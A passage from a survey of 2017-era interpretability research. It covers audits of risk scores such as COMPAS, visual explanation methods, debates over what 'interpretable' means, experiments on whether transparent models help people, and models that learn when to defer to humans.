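Tan and colleagues checked the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights from 126,457 stops and gave all other variables zero weight. The other was a Chicago police score that, according to the police, used 8 of 16 available variables. The mimic model gave weight only to those eight.

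They then examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Compared with actual outcomes, it rated Black defendants and women as too risky and white defendants as not risky enough. The score matched the outcomes in how risk varied with the number of earlier offenses. Tan and colleagues warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against Black people, in which case the comparison would understate the problem.

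The evidence for COMPAS is weaker than for the other scores. The mimic model's typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and a more complex model did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data barely helped, which suggests that the main problem was missing variables rather than too few people. Tan and colleagues designed a test for missing variables, based on the idea that if the black box uses one that predicts outcomes, the mimic model and the outcome model should make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores.

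COMPAS therefore probably uses information that the auditors did not have. If that information is related to race, its effect could appear in the mimic model as an effect of race. The audit is good evidence of a disparity but does not show how COMPAS produces it.

With this method, the auditor does not have to suspect a particular fault, whereas a tester in the pneumonia example would have had to think of asthma. Among loans from the company Lending Club, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. The company's score reflected only part of this change, possibly because the company was slow to update it.

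Images have no named variables to compare, so other researchers generated explanations in words. In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) worked with a system that names a bird's species and describes the features that identify it. The system had learned what is typical of each species, so it sometimes mentioned features that were not in the picture. For example, it described one Pigeon Guillemot's black beak as orange.

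Their solution generates 100 candidate explanations for each picture and splits them into phrases such as "red head". One network finds the part of the image that best matches each phrase and scores the match. Another, the phrase-critic, combines these results into a single score *S* for the explanation. Hendricks and colleagues trained it on pairs of descriptions, one correct and one with a color or size changed, such as "black head" for "red head". The penalty for each pair is

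max(0, S(wrong) − S(correct) + 1)

This is zero only if the correct description scores at least one point higher. The final ranking also includes fluency, because the critic could otherwise give a higher score to a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice.

On 100 random test images, 85% of the features the explanations mentioned were in the picture, compared with 79% when the system ranked sentences by fluency alone. If each explanation mentions about three features, this gap is roughly two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real.

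Even a correct description may not give the reason for the classifier's decision. Hendricks and colleagues aimed only to justify the answer, not to describe the network's internal activity. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Explanations*, found that the two can be very different. Their network selects parts of an image to focus on once when it produces an answer and again when it writes an explanation. Park and colleagues compared both selections with the areas that people marked as evidence. For pictures of activities, the correlation with people's choices was 0.37 for the explanation but only 0.04 for the answer, so the explanation made the network's decision look more human than it was.

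In *InterpNET*, Barratt (2017) tried to connect the two by generating sentences from a bird classifier's internal activations. On a standard measure of similarity to human descriptions, the best version scored 37.9, compared with 32.2 for a system that used only image features. A version that used only the classifier's final probabilities scored 35.0, so about half of the gain came from information about the likely species. The measure also cannot show whether a sentence gives the classifier's reasons, because the human descriptions are of the birds, not the classifier.

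Heat maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, come more directly from the network's calculations. In *Interpretable Deep Learning applied to Plant Stress Phenotyping*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize eight diseases and other stresses in soybean leaves, with 94% accuracy. The highlighted areas tended to match the symptoms a plant pathologist had marked, though the network never saw those marks in training. Its most common mistake was to confuse two bacterial diseases that experts also find hard to tell apart. In *Learning and Visualizing Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN*, Ghadai, Balu and colleagues (2017) extended heat maps to three-dimensional designs.

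*A Forward-Backward Approach for Visualizing Information Flow in Deep Networks* (Balu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) presents only example pictures as evidence. It reports less visual noise than an existing method, but the user decides how much of the network's activity to include. Including about 10% lost important features and including nearly all of it produced a noisy picture, so a clean picture may reflect the user's setting more than the network.

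Kulynych and Troncoso (2017), in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, applied a measure of voting power to model inputs. For a model with yes-or-no inputs, it counts how often changing one input changes the answer, across every combination of the others. An input that scores zero can be removed without changing any answer. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so a heart-scan model with 22 inputs required about 2 million (2²¹) for each one. The scores were also very similar to those from a measure that needs much less computation. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) later made the approach practical for decision trees, where it gave nearly the same results as the better-known Shapley values.

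Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, removed filters from an image network to see which ones mattered. Each filter responds to a particular visual pattern. Removing 102 of the 256 filters in one layer lowered accuracy only from 57% to 54%. Of the first 20 filters removed from the network's first layer, 17 responded to color. Abbasi-Asl and Yu took this as a sign that shape matters more than color for recognizing objects, but that conclusion also depends on how many of the layer's filters respond to color in total.

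The table lists all 17 of the remaining papers. The proceedings index does not give authors, so the last six rows use titles.

| Paper | Approach | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wilms and colleagues | Readable model | Forecasts sales from a small number of recent effects |
| Rukat and colleagues | Readable model | Finds sets of product attributes that belong together |
| *MinimalRNN* | Readable model | Simplifies a recurrent network |
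| Seto and colleagues | Readable model | Tests whether a topic model's assumptions fit the text |
| Park and colleagues | Explanation | Collects human explanations and trains a network to write and point |
| Barratt | Explanation | Turns a classifier's activations into sentences |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Explanation | Highlights symptoms on soybean leaves and estimates their severity |
| Ghadai and colleagues | Explanation | Highlights drilled holes that are difficult to manufacture |
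| Balu and colleagues | Explanation | Traces an image network's prediction back to pixels |
| Kulynych and Troncoso | Explanation | Scores inputs by how often they change the answer |
| Abbasi-Asl and Yu | Explanation | Removes filters to find out which ones matter |
| *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior* | Explanation | Uses prediction scores to study a classifier |
| *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation* | Explanation | Uses a measure of difference between probability distributions to sharpen visual explanations |
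| *Probability Series Expansion Classifier that is Interpretable by Design* | Readable model | Builds a classifier from a series of probability terms |
| *Revealing structure components of the retina by deep learning networks* | Application | Uses deep networks to study the structure of the retina |
| *Subgroup Identification and Interpretation with Bayesian Nonparametric Models in Health Care Claims Data* | Application | Looks for subgroups in health care claims |
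| *Provenance and Pseudo-Provenance for Seeded Learning-Based Automated Test Generation* | Application | Deals with the origins of automatically generated software tests |

### Later publication

Some of the papers later appeared in full. Tan and colleagues published theirs at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, and a longer *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) followed the extended abstract. *Predict Responsibly*, one of the four papers on evaluation and trust, appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2018. In other cases the longer paper came first. Park and colleagues condensed *Attentive Explanations* (2016), and Abbasi-Asl and Yu applied a method from their *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), released that May. Nagasubramanian, Singh and colleagues continued the soybean work in *Usefulness of interpretability methods to explain deep learning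 based plant stress phenotyping* (2020), which compared seven explanation methods on the same kind of images.

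## Evaluation of explanations and trust in models

Many of the explanation methods at the symposium were presented with example pictures or with scores for how closely their sentences resembled human-written ones. These results do not show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, or whether it helps people who rely on the model. Four contributed papers and one invited talk addressed these questions.

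### What people want from an explanation

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) takes its title from an invented quotation in which a researcher complains that doctors will not accept a neural network's cancer diagnosis without a reason. Lipton considered the discomfort behind such complaints well founded, but thought the complaints did not define a research problem. Few researchers had asked doctors what they would not accept or what they wanted instead.

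Meanwhile, researchers used the word "interpretable" in several senses. Some meant that a model was simple, others that each number in it had an intuitive meaning, or that raising an input always moved the output in the same direction. Others used the word for any model with a post-hoc explanation. Lipton compared a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, with a human decision-maker, for whom the answers are nearly opposite:

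| Sense of "interpretable" | Linear model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Is simple | Yes | No |
| Explains its decisions in words | Perhaps, with a post-hoc method | Yes |
| Explains what in the world the decision depends on | No | Yes |

Opponents of interpretability sometimes argue that nobody should demand explanations from machines, because people cannot explain their own decisions either. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to get them to California. His example shows that human explanations are useful, but it does not show that they are accurate, since a speaker could give a sensible reason that was not the real one. Lipton accepted that people may lie or leave things out.

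No explanation method could meet some of the demands. If borrowers want the decision-maker to understand what a loan is, explaining a model that has only learned patterns from past loans will not satisfy them. A linear model is also no better than a neural network at distinguishing causes from coincidences. Lipton therefore wanted the people affected to help decide which demands matter before researchers design methods to meet them. By contrast, researchers can build a classifier for ripe fruit without consulting the produce industry much, because everyone already agrees on the task.

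A later experiment supports the complaint that researchers were guessing. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) asked clinicians and machine learning experts to rate several kinds of evidence about a neural network. Clinicians found linear approximations of the network the least useful, whereas the machine learning experts had expected these to raise doctors' confidence about as much as decision trees would. The result needs confirmation with more data, but it matters because researchers had put a lot of work into such approximations.

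Consulting people does not resolve their disagreements. For example, a rejected applicant may want to see the whole credit model, while the lender wants to keep it secret. Lipton called the choice between such demands a normative question but did not propose a way to answer it.

Lipton was also on the afternoon panel that Caruana moderated. NIPS's official page, *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017), has no summary of the discussion, but hindupuravinash links to a recording.

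Researchers still disagreed about interpretability in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). Melanie Mitchell called it one of the field's most important challenges, while Kyunghyun Cho considered it extremely useful but perhaps not necessary. Like LeCun in the debate, Cho used the example of drugs, but he added that knowing how a drug works helps doctors predict which patients will benefit. Lipton still thought the topic was among the most confused in machine learning, and said that the economic role of an interpretability method was often "to placate a consumer".

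### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation can satisfy people without accurately describing the model. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. For example, if the format is a decision tree with at most ten levels, the descriptive explanation is the tree within that limit whose predictions are closest to the model's. A persuasive explanation gives up some of this accuracy to suit its users' knowledge, expectations or preferences.

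Herman worried that human evaluation could gradually move the field towards explanations that people like, without anyone deciding to sacrifice accuracy. People trust and understand an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe, so methods that fit those beliefs will tend to score higher if researchers measure users' trust or understanding. Conferences then publish the higher-scoring methods, and other researchers copy them.

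One of the two remedies Herman proposed is to build the most faithful explanation first, check it against the model automatically, and only then adapt it for people. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree with 40 levels and then cut it to ten. Anyone could then measure how much less accurate the smaller tree was.

The other remedy is to include users' expectations explicitly when generating the explanation. Adding Herman's term to an ordinary measure of faithfulness gives, summed over all cases:

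minimize (model − explanation)² + C · (user's expectation − explanation)²

Here *C*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. Suppose a pneumonia model puts an asthmatic patient's risk of death at 5%, while the doctor expects 20%. With *C* = 0, the explanation gives the model's figure of 5%. With *C* = 1, it gives 12.5%, halfway between the model's figure and the doctor's. The doctor would find this more believable, but it would hide half of the discrepancy that should have warned the doctor of a problem. The formula's advantage is that it makes the compromise visible and lets a designer set *C* to zero. Herman also noted that users' expectations are expensive to record, and that any trait the designer leaves out would still bias the result.

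The paper has no experiments, and Herman's argument depends on the assumption that human traits predict which explanations score well. One example of the danger is Park and colleagues' image network, whose explanations looked more human than its decisions were. A single system cannot show that a whole field has drifted. However, *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) found an apparent consensus in conceptual work that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. By that standard, a faithful explanation of a model with counterintuitive reasoning would score low.

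Herman's two categories also overlap. Herman allows a format's definition to include a size limit, so a ten-level tree counts as descriptive, but elsewhere treats limiting complexity as a persuasive technique. Shortening an explanation is usually less harmful than adjusting it to the reader's beliefs, because readers can see that a short explanation leaves things out but not that someone has moved a number towards what they expected.

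Researchers can test faithfulness without asking people. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust* describes a test in which researchers generate artificial data from a known rule and check whether the explanation recovers that rule. If it does not, either the explanation or the model could be at fault. Tan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing their audit method on a police formula whose weights they knew, but no such formula is available for most black boxes.

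### Pictures and intuition

People often judge a visual explanation by whether they recognize something in it. Offert (2017) argued in *"I know it when I see it"* that producing the picture involves two technical steps of interpreting the network before anyone looks at it.

The first step is compression. A network represents an image as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. People can picture at most three dimensions, so any visualization loses some of the relationships between points.

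To show what a neuron responds to, researchers adjust an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. This alone often produces meaningless noise, so they add a constraint that favors realistic images. If a viewer recognizes a dog in the result, the dog may come partly from what the network learned and partly from the constraint.

Offert also doubted that the network's internal states correspond to human ideas at all. Some programs represent words as points and answer questions such as "what is to woman what king is to man?" by calculating a new point and listing the words nearest to it. The new point may lie between words and have no name. Offert called such states "non-concepts", which people can describe only by what they are not.

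The main example is a network that Yahoo released to detect pornography. Gabriel Goh generated the images that the network rated least pornographic. "Not pornography" has no particular appearance, yet the images showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as safe examples in training. Offert took this to show how a very specific idea of what is safe had become part of the model.

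The example also supports visualization, since the images suggested something about training data that Yahoo had not released. But Goh's method used a second network to make the images look natural, so by Offert's argument some of the scenery might have come from that network. Outsiders could not tell without the training data.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) later tested such pictures on people. The synthetic images helped participants predict what would activate part of a network, but real photographs helped more. Participants differed widely on how intuitive the synthetic images seemed. Their ratings improved significantly during the experiment for only one of the three parts of the network tested, and only slightly. How well people felt they understood the images was therefore an unreliable guide to the information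 in them.

More recent work has tried to automate these judgments. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how easily a person could see the common theme in examples of a concept, and whether the examples mix several meanings. Its user studies compared such scores with human perception. Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanations improve people's decisions, because a concept can be clear to people yet hardly affect the model's output. The scores are also meant to help improve models, and designers who optimize for them could cause the drift Herman described.

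### Whether seeing inside a model helps

A more direct test is to give people a model and measure what they do with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people. Wallach was also an author, and Vaughan's talk had the same title. The paper first appeared two months after the symposium, so the talk may have covered only some of the experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) later published the experiments at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction.

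In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Four groups had help from a model, and a fifth did not. The four groups saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and participants either saw how much each input added to the price or saw a black box.

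After ten practice apartments, participants in the four model groups saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The experiment deliberately ended with two apartments that the model priced far too high, a one-bedroom with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three. The model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were.

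People who saw the clear two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, since people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but worse estimates than the model alone.

Seeing inside the model made people worse at catching its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, and their estimates stayed closer to its inflated price than those of people with a black box. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ clearly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. In a later analysis, estimates for that apartment were less accurate with a clear model than with a black box, and most accurate with no model.

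The other three experiments tested possible reasons for these results.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of a clear model on catching mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical US prices | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
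| 4 | 800 | Half of the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box. Labeling the black box a "human expert" also made no clear difference.

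Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the layout removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. The results for the clear eight-input model, which displayed the most information, also fit. In the first two experiments, people who used it made the worst guesses about the model's predictions and the worst price estimates for ordinary apartments.

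The first experiment also showed that asking people about their trust is not enough. Participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment. The ratings in *What is Interpretable?* have the same weakness, because they record what clinicians found useful without showing whether it improved their decisions.

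This is strong evidence that a readable model does not automatically help its users, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, registered their hypotheses in advance and found the harmful effect in three of the four experiments. It is weaker evidence about interpretability in general, since the participants used only one kind of model and all of the unusual apartments had too many bathrooms. The participants were also laypeople, and an experienced real estate agent might have noticed the problem at once.

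The researchers had read the model, seen that it valued extra bathrooms too highly, and designed the traps around that weakness. They acknowledged that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped experts looking for faults in advance, as it had helped the doctors who read the pneumonia rules, but it hindered people judging one case at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until a user asks for them, and having users make their own estimate first.

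### Passing a case to a person

In the apartment experiments, people overruled the model's correct predictions and trusted its wrong ones too much. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that learns which cases to decide and which to pass to a person. The details here come from a revision made after the symposium.

In an older approach, rejection learning, a model passes on the cases it is unsure about, and each pass has a fixed cost in training. This ignores how good the person is at those cases. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the person's own expected mistakes. In simplified form, the model learns to minimize

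Σ [(1 − s) · model's loss + s · person's loss]

where the loss measures how wrong an answer is, and *s* is 1 if the model passes the case and 0 if it answers. Designers can add a charge for the person's time. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's loss is the same for every case.

They illustrate the idea with a skin cancer model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, used by a doctor who is even worse at it. Suppose that 100 patients have suspicious moles, 80 of them dark and 20 pale. The model is wrong on 10% of the dark moles and 30% of the pale ones, and the doctor on 5% and 40%. The expected numbers of mistakes are:

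| Who decides | Dark moles | Pale moles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Doctor alone | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Model passes the cases it is unsure about (pale) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Model passes the cases the doctor does better (dark) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Referring the uncertain cases to the doctor is worse here than using either the model or the doctor alone. Better calibration would not help, because the model's confidence on pale moles already matches its error rate. The model has no information about the doctor's error rate. Even the best arrangement requires 80 referrals to prevent four of the model's mistakes. If 20 referrals are worse than one mistake, the model should handle every case.

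The same method can make decisions fairer. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates between groups, so the model could keep more of the cases where the person was biased.

The experiments used a second neural network in place of real decision-makers and gave it information that the model did not have. On data about criminal defendants, this information was whether the defendant had later committed a violent offense, which is part of the answer the second network was supposed to predict. The second network was wrong 24% of the time and the model 29%.

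In one test, the researchers made the stand-in unreliable by reversing its answers for younger defendants 30% of the time. The model learned to send it fewer of those cases, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the stand-in or an ordinary model alone. This shows that the method can detect and work around a consistent weakness. A real judge's weaknesses may be less regular, and could change once the judge knows that a model is selecting the cases.

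The method also needs past examples of cases where the model fails. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to invent their three-bathroom apartment because their sales data contained no suitable example. A model trained on the same data to decide when to defer would have been unlikely to pass that apartment to a person.
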